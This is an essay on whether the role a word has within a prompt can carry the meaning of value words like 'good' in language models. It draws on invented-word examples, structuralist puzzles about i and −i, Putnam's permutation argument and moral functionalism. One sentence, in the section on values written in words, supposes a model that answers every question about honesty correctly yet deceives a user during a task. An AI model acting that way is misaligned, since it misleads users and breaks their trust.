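# Can roles within a context carry the meaning of value concepts in AI?

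## What would it mean for a value word to get its meaning from its role?

Conceptual role theories, a family of views in the philosophy of language and mind, hold that a word gets its meaning from how it connects with other words and thoughts. Opponents answer that a word also needs a tie to something outside language, such as the things it names. Most of the stock examples in the dispute are nouns like "water". Value words, which people use to evaluate or to guide (good, bad, right, wrong, ought), are harder to explain. Nobody can point at goodness as they can at a glass of water, which suggests that the meaning of these words comes mostly from their relations to other words. But people also expect someone who calls an act wrong to be at least a little reluctant to do it, and it is hard to see how relations among words could produce that reluctance.

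Large language models have made part of this dispute testable. They can use an invented word correctly after reading a few sentences that relate it to other words. A word like "good" might get its whole meaning in the same way, from its relations to other words, or it might need something more.

### How a language model handles a word

Software first cuts a language model's input text into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words such as "-ing", or punctuation marks. Each token then becomes a vector, a long list of numbers. A token's vector before context affects it is called its embedding. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how the model predicts text from these vectors and how training adjusts it. The model uses the vectors of the text so far to estimate a probability for every token that might come next. During training, an automatic procedure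 compares this estimate with the token that actually followed, then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that govern all its calculations, to make that token slightly more probable. GPT-3, an early large model, had more than a hundred billion weights. Over an enormous body of text, these adjustments give similar vectors to tokens that occur in similar contexts. Linguists in the 1950s had already proposed that one can infer a word's meaning from the contexts in which it appears, and language model training applies this idea.

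After training, the weights stay fixed in ordinary use. A user supplies a prompt, the text that the model has to answer or continue, which may contain instructions, examples or definitions. In-context learning is performing a task from such material with no change to the weights. An invented word helps show what the prompt contributes and what the weights contribute. The weights hold nothing about that particular word, so whatever the model does with it comes from the prompt and from general patterns that the weights picked up from other words.

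### Roles, in all of language and in one prompt

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, use postage stamps to explain conceptual role. A stamp could be made of clear glass, be larger than a house for a very large parcel, or exist only online, and people would still recognise it as a stamp. All of these stamps have the same place among other concepts, in that people pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. Piantadosi and Hill take another example, f = ma, from the philosopher Ned Block. The equation states how force, mass and acceleration are related without defining any of them, and people think with it well while knowing little about what force or mass ultimately is.

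To state a word's structural role exactly, one can take some sentences that contain the word and replace it with X. The role is the condition that anything in the place of X must meet. For example, "One pays for an X and attaches it to a letter so that somebody delivers the letter" describes much of the role of "stamp" without naming stamps. Such a description becomes less informative as one replaces more of the other words. If one also replaces "pays", "letter" and "delivers", little remains except grammar.

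Grammar alone can tell a reader something about an unfamiliar word. In 1903 the schoolmaster Andrew Ingraham offered the sentence "The gostak distims the doshes". *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) explains that an English speaker can conclude from it that doshes are countable and that a gostak can distim them.

A word can have a role across all of a model's training text and within a single prompt. Training leaves a trace of the first role in the weights. For a word like "good", that trace is part of its stored meaning, which is everything the weights associate with the word before any prompt arrives. A prompt can also give a word a role, called its in-context role, even if the word never occurred in training. For a familiar word, the two roles may agree or conflict.

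### Tove and blick

Here is a short prompt in which "tove" stands where English has "good" and "blick" where English has "bad". In version A the words around them are familiar:

> People praise tove acts and punish blick ones. No act is both tove and blick. People who often do tove acts are heroes, and people who often do blick acts are crooks.

In version B every value word is an invention:

> People dran tove acts and sporl blick ones. No act is both tove and blick. People who often do tove acts are fendles, and people who often do blick acts are gorps.

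A reader of version A can quickly tell that "tove" is a word of approval, because they already know what "praise", "punish", "heroes" and "crooks" mean in the rest of English. They can't be sure which word of approval it is, since "brave", "generous" and "lawful" would all fit.

In Version B, the reader can tell that "tove" and "blick" describe acts and exclude each other, that dranning goes with tove acts and sporling with blick ones, and that fendles and gorps are kinds of people, but not whether any of this concerns value. The same sentences would make sense if "tove" meant public and "blick" private, "dran" meant film and "sporl" hide, and fendles were performers and gorps recluses. Even if told that the words are evaluative, the reader still cannot tell which side is the good one, because exchanging "tove" with "blick", "dran" with "sporl" and "fendle" with "gorp" throughout gives a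 passage that makes the same claims in a different order (mathematicians call such an exchange an automorphism). The reader could guess, because English speakers tend to mention the favourable term first, as in "good and bad", but that clue comes from a habit of English writers, and reversing the clauses would reverse the guess.

Language models may be able to extract more from nonsense than human readers expect. In *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, Lupyan and Yang (2026) took 150 passages from podcasts, screenplays and fiction and replaced the content words with nonsense strings. They kept word endings, punctuation, numerals and small words such as "the" and "must". They had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 translate the results into normal English and measured how close each translation came to the original, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average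 was .59, compared with .43 when they matched a translation with a random other passage of the same genre. Replacing every content word with the single string "BLANK", so that the model could not see which words recurred, made no reliable difference. Removing auxiliary verbs like "must" and "can" lowered the average to .56.

These passages resemble version B but are richer. They are hundreds of words long, and they contain many small asymmetries because nobody built them to be symmetrical. The results also depend heavily on stored knowledge. Models that had learned only to predict text could not do the task at all, and only reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did it well. Lupyan and Yang conclude that the ability requires a large amount of pretraining, though the training text need not include the original passage. In effect, the model matches the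 structure of the nonsense to patterns from ordinary English. One familiar word can narrow the match a great deal. When Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas gave OpenAI's o3 a garbled post by someone wondering whether a Dutch breakfast bacon is safe to eat raw, it produced a translation about the flavour enhancer MSG. When they restored the word "Netherlands", the topic became smoked beef in a Dutch supermarket.

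Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered some value words but not others in another of the paper's examples, a sports report about an American football player that the model translated on the day it appeared. In the original, one fine season "doesn't mean we ought to forget about" seven earlier years of "relative mediocrity". The translation correctly rendered "ought to" as "should" and "a career year" as "a great season", but "relative mediocrity" became "steady growth". The model had recovered the sentence's structure, including the place for a description of the earlier years, but had put a favorable description there. One phrase in one translation is little evidence of how often such reversals happen, but it shows that a translation can be largely right overall while reversing the original's evaluation.

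Models probably already have slight associations with "tove", because Lewis Carroll used it in "Jabberwocky" ("the slithy toves") and their training data includes plenty of text about that poem. A careful experiment would use newly invented strings.

### Ties to something outside the words

Suppose a system that knows no language receives a Chinese dictionary written entirely in Chinese. It can look up any string of characters, but it will find only more strings, never a horse or a river. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used this example in 1990 to pose what he called the symbol grounding problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models face a version of it, with vectors in place of symbols. Grounding here means a connection between a word and something other than words, but researchers also use the term more loosely. Coelho Mollo and Millière found five senses in use,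 including "relational grounding", which refers to a word's connections to other words and so is the same thing as structural role.

Four kinds of tie matter for value words: instances, perception, causal links and motivation. Instances are the plainest. A child learns "kind" partly because adults apply it to particular acts in front of her. Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, reports the philosopher Anders Søgaard's view that this pointing game remains crucial to understanding language, however well models play other language games. Perception links a word to what a creature senses, as "football" goes with the sight of a pitch and the sound of a kick, or "bad", perhaps, with the feel of a burn. Causal links can be much longer. In a later post on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that people learn about quarks and ancient cities through testimony,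 instruments and books, and that text carries the imprint of the world its writers live in. It is disputed whether such a chain lets a text-trained model refer to anything. Motivation links judging an act good to being moved to do it. It is not one of the five senses of grounding, probably because the grounding debate grew up around words like "coconut", which aren't expected to motivate anyone.

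A prompt can imitate some of these ties without supplying them. Adding "Returning a lost purse is tove" to version B gives the reader what looks like an instance of "tove". For a model that processes only text, though, the sentence connects "tove" with the stored meaning of "returning a lost purse", which links it to words other than value words but not to anything outside language.

Stored meaning makes role and grounding even harder to separate. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, argues that the relations among words in training text are traces of what people did with those words in the world, such as telling cases apart, correcting one another, and returning to the same topic. If that is right, the stored role of "praise" reflects centuries of people praising things, whereas "dran" has no such history. Any argument that grounds a model's words in the history of their use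 therefore applies far more easily to version A than to version B.

### Four things that meaning might require

People who disagree about whether a role can "carry the meaning" of a value word often have different ideas of what the role would have to do. At least four of these ideas are worth distinguishing.

The least demanding use of a value word is inference. If someone states that Mira's act was tove, the reader can conclude that it was not blick and, in version B, that people dran it. Version B supports these conclusions as firmly as version A, since they depend only on how the terms are linked. People mostly use f = ma for this kind of inference.

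To grasp a value concept's polarity, a reader must also be able to tell the concept from its opposite. Piantadosi and Hill say that a concept's role may include its valence, meaning its positive or negative charge. Version A conveys valence through the words "praise" and "punish". A reader of version B can draw every inference correctly and still not know whether being a fendle is good or bad.

Application means using the word correctly on new cases. The classic example of lacking this ability is an octopus imagined by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. It taps an undersea telegraph cable, learns the statistics of the messages between two castaways, and imitates them well enough to join in. In Piantadosi and Hill's retelling, the octopus could use the word "coconut" expertly but could not pick out a coconut. They reply that it lacks one part of the concept, physical appearance,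 but has others. With version A, a reader can begin to apply "tove" by asking whether people generally praise the act. That method relies entirely on prior knowledge of what people praise, and it fails if the people in the prompt have unusual tastes. Version B gives the reader no way to apply the word to an act that the prompt does not mention.

Guidance is the one requirement specific to value words. An agent meets it when judging an act to be tove makes the agent more likely to do it. An agent can meet every other requirement without meeting this one. A competent swindler draws the right inferences about honesty, distinguishes it from dishonesty, recognises it in new cases, and still cheats. Guidance can also exist without the rest, as when an animal with no words avoids what hurts it. The sentences of version A describe what other people praise and punish. Finding out whether they change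 a model's behaviour requires studying the model, because analysing the prompt can't show it.

Rhee similarly treats reference as a cluster of abilities (using expressions, distinguishing cases, accepting corrections, explaining relations), while others look for a single link between word and object. If meaning involves several abilities, a word's role may be enough for drawing inferences with it but not for applying it to cases. The question of whether roles carry the meaning of "good" can then have different answers for inference and application.

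### Values written in words

The distinction matters in practice because companies now specify the values of AI systems in ordinary prose. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and conduct that the company intends for its model Claude, using words such as "good", "wise" and "ethical" without first defining them. When the document uses an ethical term without further explanation, Anthropic means it "to signify whatever it normally does when used in that context". Anthropic reasons that people can be ethical without settling what "goodness" is, by drawing on a practice of using such words, arguing about them and testing them against cases.

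That approach relies on stored meaning. The web edition of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* explains that Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default because Claude was trained on human text. The constitution is also used in training, so its influence does not depend on a prompt alone. A developer who coins a term in a prompt, or redefines an existing word there, relies much more on the word's role in context, which is closer to version A.

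Either way, the words can fail at different points. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that whatever concepts language models have may not match human ones, given how differently the models acquired them, but they offer no evidence that this is so for "good" or "harm". Such a mismatch could leave a model's inferences intact and appear only when the model applies the word to cases that nobody thought to discuss in its specification. If the word failed to guide action, a model could answer every written question about honesty correctly and still deceive a user in the middle of a task.

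## Can a structure tell its own elements apart?

A reader of the wholly invented version of the tove passage can swap "tove" and "blick", along with the words that go with each, without changing the passage's claims. Mathematicians have long known of structures that allow this kind of swap, and since the late 1990s philosophers have argued over what they show about mathematical objects. The mathematical cases are a good place to start because everyone agrees on how complex numbers add and multiply, while people may disagree about how "good" relates to "praise". The cases also show that relations can leave two separate questions open: which element has which place in a structure, and which objects in the world occupy those places.

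### Structures and their symmetries

A structure consists of elements and relations among them. Three people of different heights form a structure with the relation "taller than", and the natural numbers (0, 1, 2, ...) form one with the relation "less than". Two structures are isomorphic when we can pair their elements one to one, with none left over, so that a relation holds among elements of one structure exactly when the corresponding relation holds among their partners. Such a pairing is called an isomorphism. For example, three people of different heights are isomorphic to three cities of different sizes with the relation "larger than", because we can pair the tallest person with the largest city, the second tallest with the second largest, and the shortest with the smallest.

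An automorphism is an isomorphism from a structure to itself. Every structure has a trivial one, which leaves each element where it is. A structure with no other automorphism is rigid. Wigglesworth (2018), in *Non-eliminative Structuralism, Fregean Abstraction, and Non-rigid Structures*, discusses a very small non-rigid structure with two points, n and m, and an arrow from each to the other. Swapping the points puts each arrow where the other was, so the structure is unchanged. Deleting the arrow from m to n makes the structure rigid, because the swap would then require that missing arrow. An automorphism can move a structure's elements but not its relations, which will matter later for computer circuits.

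Ketland (2006) gives two infinite examples in *Structuralism and the identity of indiscernibles*. The natural numbers under "less than" are rigid. Only 0 has nothing below it, so 0 has to stay in place. Then 1 has to stay because it is the only number with just 0 below it, and so on. The integers, which continue without end in both directions, are not rigid under the same relation, because adding 1 to every integer moves them all but leaves their order unchanged.

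Whether two elements can trade places also depends on which relations one counts. Under addition alone, one can exchange every integer with its negative, since −(m + n) = (−m) + (−n). But Doherty and Dewhurst (2022) note in *Structuralism, indiscernibility, and physical computation* that this works only if one leaves out multiplication. Otherwise, 1 × 1 = 1 would become (−1) × (−1) = −1, which is false.

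### Why no description tells i from −i

The complex numbers are the numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are real numbers and i is a square root of −1. The other square root is −i, because (−i) × (−i) also equals −1. Conjugation turns a + bi into a − bi, so it exchanges i with −i and leaves every real number in place. Showing that it is an automorphism requires checking that conjugating before an addition or multiplication gives the same result as conjugating afterwards.

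The sum of two complex numbers, a + bi and c + di, is (a + c) + (b + d)i, and the conjugate of that sum is (a + c) − (b + d)i. Conjugating first gives a − bi and c − di, which also add up to (a + c) − (b + d)i.

Multiplication takes one more step, because i² has to become −1:

- (a + bi)(c + di) = ac + adi + bci + bdi² = (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i, and the conjugate of this is (ac − bd) − (ad + bc)i.
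- (a − bi)(c − di) = ac − adi − bci + bdi² = (ac − bd) − (ad + bc)i.

The results agree, so conjugation preserves both addition and multiplication. It is the only automorphism of the complex numbers, other than the identity, that fixes every real number.

It follows that any description of i in terms of addition and multiplication also fits −i. *Grades of Discrimination* (Button, 2015) states the general result that an isomorphism preserves the truth of every formula in the structure's vocabulary. This is because complicated descriptions are built from simple ones. An equation such as x² + 1 = 0 holds of i exactly when it holds of −i, because conjugation preserves the operations in it. Joining equations with "and" or putting "not" in front of them can't introduce a difference. Adding "there is a number such that" can't either, because if some number y makes the description true of i, the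 conjugate of y makes it true of −i. For example, (1 + i)/√2 is a square root of i, and its conjugate, (1 − i)/√2, is a square root of −i.

We can't single out i as the positive root, because "positive" requires an ordering, and Ketland shows that no ordering of the complex numbers is definable from addition and multiplication. If "−i is less than i" were true under such an ordering, conjugation would make "i is less than −i" true as well, but an ordering allows only one of them. Textbooks draw i above the horizontal axis and −i below it, but students whose textbook had all its diagrams upside down would learn the same algebra.

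### The Burgess–Keränen objection

These facts became a philosophical problem because of a theory about what numbers are. Mathematicians can define the number 2 as a set in several ways. One standard definition uses a set with two members and another uses a set with one, and nothing in arithmetic favours either. Stewart Shapiro, among others, concluded that a number is a position in a structure, and that there is nothing more to it than its relations to the other positions. His version of the view is called ante rem structuralism because it holds that structures exist independently of anything that exemplifies them.

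Burgess, in *Putting Structuralism in Its Place*, recalls how he came across the difficulty. He was reviewing a book in which Shapiro compared positions in a number system to positions on a baseball team, and he wondered why anyone would choose baseball for an international readership. Then he realised that baseball, unlike other team sports he knew, has no symmetrical pairs of left and right positions. Shapiro's mathematical examples had no symmetries either. The book covered √2, which cannot trade places with any other real number, but left out i. Burgess mentioned this in passing in his 1999 review, and Jukka Keränen independently developed it into an objection, published in 2001. Following Ketland's reconstruction, one can set it out like this:

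1. A mathematical object is a position in a structure, and only its relations to other positions make it the position it is.
2. So if an automorphism carries one position to another, they are the same position.
3. Conjugation is an automorphism of the complex numbers, and it carries i to −i.
4. So i = −i.
5. But i ≠ −i. If they were equal, 2i would be 0, so i would be 0, and its square would be 0 instead of −1.

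Since 3 and 5 are provable, a structuralist has to give up 1 or explain why 2 does not follow from it. The Euclidean plane raises the same problem as the complex numbers. As Wigglesworth points out, an automorphism of the plane can map any point to any other, so the same reasoning would leave the plane with a single point.

A parallel objection applies to any theory that equates a word's meaning with its structural role. If an automorphism exchanges two words, they have the same structural role, so the theory implies that they mean the same thing. "Tove" and "blick" would then be synonyms, even though, according to the passage, no act is both.

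### Distinct without being distinguishable

James Ladyman answered the objection in 2005 by looking for a relation between i and −i instead of a description of either. On his view, two positions are distinct if some irreflexive relation holds between them, meaning a relation that nothing has to itself. The numbers i and −i add up to 0, but i does not add up to 0 with itself. Ketland points out that 0 does, so the relation "adds up to 0 with" is irreflexive only if it is restricted to numbers other than 0.

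Caulton and Butterfield (2011), in *On Kinds of Indiscernibility in Logic and Metaphysics*, place this kind of difference among several others. Two things are absolutely discernible when some description fits one and not the other. Among the natural numbers, "nothing is less than it" fits 0 and not 1. Two things are relatively discernible when a relation holds from one to the other but not back. Among the integers, any description in terms of order that fits 3 also fits 5, but 3 is less than 5 and not the reverse. The numbers i and −i are only weakly discernible, because a relation holds between them in both directions but neither number bears it to itself. Their physical example is a pair of particles whose spins are always opposite, although neither particle has a spin of its own that would distinguish it from the other. Caulton and Butterfield reserve the word "individual" for things that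 are absolutely discernible from everything else, so objects can be distinct without being individuals.

Ketland objects that Ladyman's relation relies on what it was supposed to explain. The statement that two numbers add up to 0 is written x + y = 0, which already contains "equals". If "equals" is allowed, one could simply offer the relation "x is not equal to y", which is irreflexive and holds between any two distinct things.

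*Realistic structuralism's identity crisis* (Button, 2006) gives a more damaging counterexample, a graph with two nodes and no lines. Each node bears to itself every relation it bears to the other, because nothing in the structure distinguishes them. Ladyman's criterion therefore implies that the graph has only one node. Button proposes a compromise. The complex numbers pass Ladyman's test, so a structuralist can still treat them as genuine objects. Claims about the two-node graph become general claims about pairs of objects from other structures, in which some relation distinguishes the members. For example, one could take two nodes with an arrow from one to the other and ignore the arrow.

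Shapiro (2008) argues in *Identity, indiscernibility, and ante rem structuralism* that a structuralist needs no criterion of this kind. Mathematicians presuppose identity whenever they call something a function or say that an equation has exactly two solutions, and they don't define it in other terms. The graph has two nodes because its definition specifies two. Button thinks this makes identity mysterious. He asks how anyone could know that what seems to be one object isn't really three, if two objects could share all their properties and relations. Normand (2018), in *Criteria of identity and the hermeneutic goal of ante rem structuralism*, also rejects the appeal to mathematical practice. We could learn about Shapiro's abstract structures from what mathematicians presuppose only if we had already accepted that mathematics is about those structures, which is the point in dispute.

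Doherty and Dewhurst find a better reason for Shapiro's conclusion in the work of David Hilbert. Around 1900, Hilbert held that if a set of axioms is consistent, the mathematical objects it defines exist. The axioms for the complex numbers are consistent, as far as anyone can tell, and they imply that −1 has two square roots. So there are two roots, whether or not any description separates them. Doherty and Dewhurst compare the roots to the left and right halves of an isosceles triangle, which are mirror images but still two halves. Similarly, the automorphism shows that the roots are symmetric, and it would take a further argument to show that they are identical.

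This seems the right answer to the objection as Burgess and Keränen posed it. Button's worry about hidden duplicates is serious for objects that people have to discover, but much less so for positions that a definition introduces, because the definition settles how many there are. The answer applies even more easily to words, since "tove" and "blick" are different strings of letters and people can count them without a theory of identity. But knowing that there are two roots, or two words, does not help anyone work out which is which, and neither does Ladyman's relation, because it holds in both directions.

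### Putting a name to one of the two

If nothing distinguishes the two roots, it is unclear how the symbol "i" could stand for one and not the other. Shapiro (2012), in *An "i" for an i*, suggests that it works like a parameter, a letter introduced partway through a proof. After showing that some number has a certain property, a mathematician writes "let b be such a number" and reasons about b. The letter looks like a name, but the rules allow only conclusions that would hold of every number with the property. Leng, in *An 'i' for an i, a truth for a truth*, retells an everyday example that Shapiro took from the linguist Craige Roberts. Someone recalls a chess set that came with an extra pawn, and adds that they never needed the extra pawn. The remark makes sense even though the box held nine white pawns and none of them in particular was the extra one.

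Burgess accepts the account of *i* in which mathematicians proved that −1 has two square roots, said in effect "Let *i* be one of them", and kept using the letter in all later mathematics. He thinks it makes no sense to ask which root they meant. He compares this question to one he credits to the logician Arthur Prior, in which someone stipulates that Bossie is one of the cows in a farmer's barn and then asks how much Bossie weighs.

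The account weakens one attraction of Shapiro's structuralism, which was that it took mathematical language at face value, treating number words as names of positions. Leng points out that if "i" is a parameter, it does not refer to any particular thing, and a critic can then ask why "0" and "1" should be any different. Burgess willingly extends the account to "the real numbers", which he treats as a parameter introduced by something like "let the real numbers be any system that satisfies these axioms".

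In *Say My Name*, Räz (2015) argues that mathematicians need names even for indiscernible positions. His example is a structure of four positions with no relations among them. Mathematicians count six ways to swap two of the positions and leave the other two in place, which requires treating the swap of 1 and 2 as different from the swap of 1 and 3. In the bare structure, however, these swaps are alike, since each exchanges two positions and leaves two in place. Räz argues that using parameters instead of names would give six rearrangements of letters, which become rearrangements of positions only once each letter stands for a fixed position.

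A mathematician may be able to count the exchanges without settling on one way of attaching the letters to the positions, because there are six whichever way one chooses. Räz has a stronger case about reference. The letters do not let anyone single out one position by its role, because all four positions have the same role.

Adding a name to the structure does not solve this. If we add the symbol "i" to the vocabulary of the complex numbers, with the axiom i² = −1, and hold the real numbers fixed, the structure becomes rigid, because an automorphism cannot move the named number. But Wigglesworth, following Shapiro, observes that the name could just as well have gone to the other root. The two choices give two rigid structures, and conjugation is an isomorphism between them, so anyone who knows only the axioms cannot tell which of the two they have.

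### Exchanging 0 and 1

Computer circuits raise the same problem in physical form. Doherty and Dewhurst describe a logic gate, a component with two inputs and one output, in which each wire carries either 5 or 0 volts. The output is 5 volts if both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 1 stands for the high voltage and 0 for the low one, the gate has the truth table for AND, on the left below. The right-hand column shows the result of swapping 0 and 1 everywhere.

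| AND | After exchanging 0 and 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 and 1 give 1 | 0 and 0 give 0 |
| 1 and 0 give 0 | 0 and 1 give 1 |
| 0 and 1 give 0 | 1 and 0 give 1 |
| 0 and 0 give 0 | 1 and 1 give 1 |

In the right-hand column, the output is 1 unless both inputs are 0, which is the table for OR. The same circuit is therefore an AND gate if an engineer reads the high voltage as "true" and an OR gate if they read it as "false". For this reason, logicians call AND and OR duals. "If and only if" and "either but not both" are also duals.

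The exchange turns the AND table into a different table, so it is not an automorphism, and the digits 0 and 1 with AND as their only operation form a rigid structure. We can describe 1 without naming it, as the digit that gives back whatever digit we combine it with. Under OR, 0 fits this description. A real symmetry appears when a circuit contains both kinds of gate and nobody has labelled the gates or the voltages. We can then exchange 0 with 1 and each AND gate with an OR gate, and every fact about which gate turns which inputs into which output remains true. Exchanging the digits alone would not work, just as exchanging "tove" with "blick" works only if we also exchange "dran" with "sporl".

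Philosophers disagree about what this shows. Oron Shagrir and Mark Sprevak argue that a circuit's structure cannot settle what it computes, and that its states must also represent something. Doherty and Dewhurst argue that structure is enough. An engineer building a computer can decide which gate to count as AND. The other gate must then be OR, and the high voltage must be "true". An engineer taking apart somebody else's computer can't make that choice at will, but Doherty and Dewhurst hold that once she knows there are two gates and how each responds to the two voltages, she knows everything about what the circuit computes.

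That is plausible for a circuit on a workbench, but less plausible for one that is connected to something. Suppose that turning each of two keys sends a high voltage to a different input of the gate, and that a high output opens a lock. The lock then opens only if both keys are turned. If we reverse all three connections, so that turning a key sends a low voltage and a low output opens the lock, either key is enough, even though the gate is the same. The difference matters to the lock's owner, but she cannot find out which arrangement she has by studying the gate alone.

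### Relabelling from outside

The trouble so far has come from symmetry, but in the late 1970s the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave an argument that applies to every structure, including rigid ones. Suppose that Ann is taller than Bo, and Bo is taller than Cy. This structure is rigid, since only Ann has nobody above her and only Cy has nobody below. Now suppose that "Ann" stands for Bo, "Bo" for Cy and "Cy" for Ann, and that "is taller than" stands for a relation that Bo bears to Cy and to Ann, and that Cy bears to Ann. "Ann is taller than Bo" is now a claim about Bo and Cy, and it is still true, because Bo bears the new relation to Cy. "Cy is taller than Ann" was false and is still false. Every other sentence formed with these words also keeps its truth value.

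Button and Walsh (2016), in *Structure and Categoricity*, call the general recipe the Push-Through Construction. It starts with any one-to-one rearrangement of the objects and moves each object's name to its replacement. It then redefines each relation to hold among the replacements exactly when the old relation held among the original objects. The replacements can be entirely new objects, provided there are enough of them.

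Relabelling and the exchange of i and −i are easy to confuse because both leave the truth value of every sentence unchanged. The exchange moves the numbers but keeps the ordinary meanings of addition and multiplication, which is possible only because the structure is symmetrical. A single relation that breaks the symmetry can prevent such an exchange, as multiplication did for the integers. In a finite rigid structure, each element has a description that fits only that element. One can list everything that holds and fails to hold among the elements and replace each name with a different letter, and only one way of matching letters to elements will make the whole list true. Relabelling keeps these descriptions but can change which element each one fits. "The one with nobody above" still picks out a single position in the order, but Bo occupies it after the relabelling. Adding more relations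 can't prevent a relabelling, since one can reinterpret those as well.

The natural response is that "taller than" does not mean that contrived relation. In Putnam's example, there are exactly as many cats as cherries, and a rearrangement sends every cat to a cherry, so the word "cat" would stand for cherries. One wants to object that it doesn't, because cats and not cherries have caused people to use the word as they do. Putnam answered that a claim about what causes what is one more claim in the theory. One can reinterpret "cause" along with everything else, and the enlarged theory will be just as true of the wrong objects. Philosophers call this the "just more theory" reply.

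Many philosophers, including David Lewis, reject Putnam's reply. As Button and Walsh put the criticism, if causation fixes what words refer to, then anyone who reinterprets the word "causation" has merely misinterpreted it. The critics seem right about cats, because a causal link between cats and the word "cat" is not a sentence, and it holds however anyone interprets the word "cause". But Putnam's reply does succeed against someone who hopes to fix reference by writing more sentences, because any sentence they add can also be reinterpreted.

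Mathematics is harder for Putnam's critics, since numbers don't cause anything. The natural numbers are rigid, and 27 is the only one with exactly twenty-seven numbers below it. One can still reinterpret arithmetic so that "27" stands for any object one likes and every theorem remains true. Shapiro holds that "27" refers to the 27th place after 0 in the natural number structure. Button and Walsh ask in reply why the word should refer to that abstract object rather than another, when people have no causal contact with either. Some philosophers of mathematics have concluded that number words do not refer to anything determinate.

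## Do the links among value words single out good from bad?

Shapiro holds that a number is a position in a structure. Moral functionalists similarly hold that "right" means whatever fills a certain position in our shared moral beliefs. Unlike arithmetic, these beliefs are also linked to judgments that particular acts are wrong, and people often act on those judgments. How well the theory can be used to distinguish good from bad depends on how much it relies on these links to judgment and behavior.

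### Three kinds of moral belief

In *Moral Functionalism*, Jackson and Pettit start from folk morality, their term for ordinary people's beliefs about which acts are right or wrong, how to reason with moral words, and how moral opinions affect behaviour. They sort these beliefs into three kinds of clause.

- Input clauses go from a description without moral words to a moral verdict, as in "Killing is typically wrong" or "Inflicting suffering is bad".
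- Internal role clauses connect moral words with one another. Many people accept that a person ought to do whatever is morally best among the options. Others find that too demanding, but they would probably agree that the best option is always permissible, which is also an internal role clause.
- Output clauses connect moral beliefs with conduct. For example, people who believe that they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians.

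Philosophers disagree about how strong the output clauses are. Some think nobody can believe an act is right without being at least inclined to do it. Others claim only that people often do what they believe they ought to.

According to moral functionalism, these clauses give moral words their meanings. Jackson and Pettit argue for this from the way people criticise ethical theories. Utilitarianism, for example, says that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. Critics object that it would sometimes have us punish an innocent person, that it forbids anything less than the best, and that nobody could live up to it. The first objection concerns an input clause, the second an internal role clause, and the third an output clause. Jackson and Pettit think that utilitarians who could answer all such objections would have nothing left to prove. Functionalism explains why,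 since those utilitarians would have shown that their theory makes the meaning-giving clauses true.

One objection is that "impermissible" keeps its meaning while people argue about whether killing is ever permissible, so the result of the argument can't be part of the meaning. Jackson and Pettit respond by asking what else could fix the meaning. Intending to mean what other people mean is not enough, because intentions can fail. Even a successful intention would ensure only that two people mean the same thing, and would not settle what they mean.

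### Defining "right" without moral words

A definition of "wrong" that mentions "permissible" seems useless if the definition of "permissible" mentions "wrong". The philosopher Frank Ramsey devised a way around such circles in the 1920s, and David Lewis later developed it. Take a very small folk morality with two moral words:

> Killing is usually wrong. Nothing wrong is permissible. People who believe that an act is wrong tend not to do it.

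Now replace each moral word with a variable and state that something fits:

> There are properties x₁ and x₂ such that killing usually has x₁, nothing has both x₁ and x₂, and people who believe that an act has x₁ tend not to do it.

This is a Ramsey sentence. It contains no moral words, and we can use it to define "wrong" as having the property in the place of x₁. Jackson and Pettit do the same for the whole of folk morality, which they write as one long sentence, T, with n moral words. Their definition of "right" is:

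y is right if and only if (∃x₁) … (∃xₙ) [y has xᵢ & T(x₁, …, xₙ)]

The symbol ∃ means "there is", and xᵢ is the variable that replaced "right". In words, an act is right exactly when there are n properties that fit all the claims of folk morality about the moral properties, and the act has the one that xᵢ stands for. These claims include how the properties relate to killing, belief and behaviour as well as to one another.

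The definition works only if exactly one sequence of properties fits folk morality. Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, criticises an earlier version of Jackson's theory for assuming that exactly one does. If the requirements of folk morality are so weak that some sequence is sure to meet them, several may meet them.

### What happened to the colour words

Lewis (1997) found in *Naming the Colours* that Ramsey's method has this same problem with colours. Red is defined as the surface property that typically causes people to have an experience of red, and an experience of red is defined as the inner state that red things typically cause. These definitions are circular. The Ramsey sentence removes the circularity, but it leaves only the claim that some surface property typically causes some inner state, which is equally true of green and the experience of green.

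More colour words make the problem worse. There are six ways to match three colours to three names, but almost forty million ways to match eleven colours to eleven names.

Lewis considers what a word refers to when several assignments fit. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap's version of the method implies that the word refers to one of the candidates but doesn't say which. Lewis's own earlier version implies that it refers to nothing. Katherine Bedard's version makes the reference indeterminate, so a sentence is true only if it is true on every assignment that fits. By 1997 Lewis was inclined to say that the reference is indeterminate if the candidates are much alike, and that the word refers to nothing if they are very different.

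Lewis's remedy for colours is to add examples. Blood is red, the sky is blue, and well-watered leaves are green. Once a few colours have names, people can pick out others by resemblance. Orange, for example, is a reddish yellow. But Lewis says such comparisons are "useless by themselves", because they work only if people have already picked out some colours.

Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that moral words may be in the same position. He called this the permutation problem, because one can swap the properties among the names and keep every clause true. People learn both colour words and moral words largely from examples and explain them largely in terms of one another. If we replace all the moral words with variables at once, the remaining description may not be detailed enough to show which property belongs to which word. Smith therefore looked for a different kind of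 analysis, in which right acts are, roughly, those we would want done if we were fully rational.

Thirty years later, in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) does not return to the permutation problem but concedes that the book's defence of morality fails for another reason. The defence required all ideally rational people to converge on the same basic desires. Smith now imagines a utilitarian and an opponent of utilitarianism who each bring their beliefs and desires into equilibrium and still disagree. The book gave no way to show, without already assuming some moral conclusions, that either had reasoned badly.

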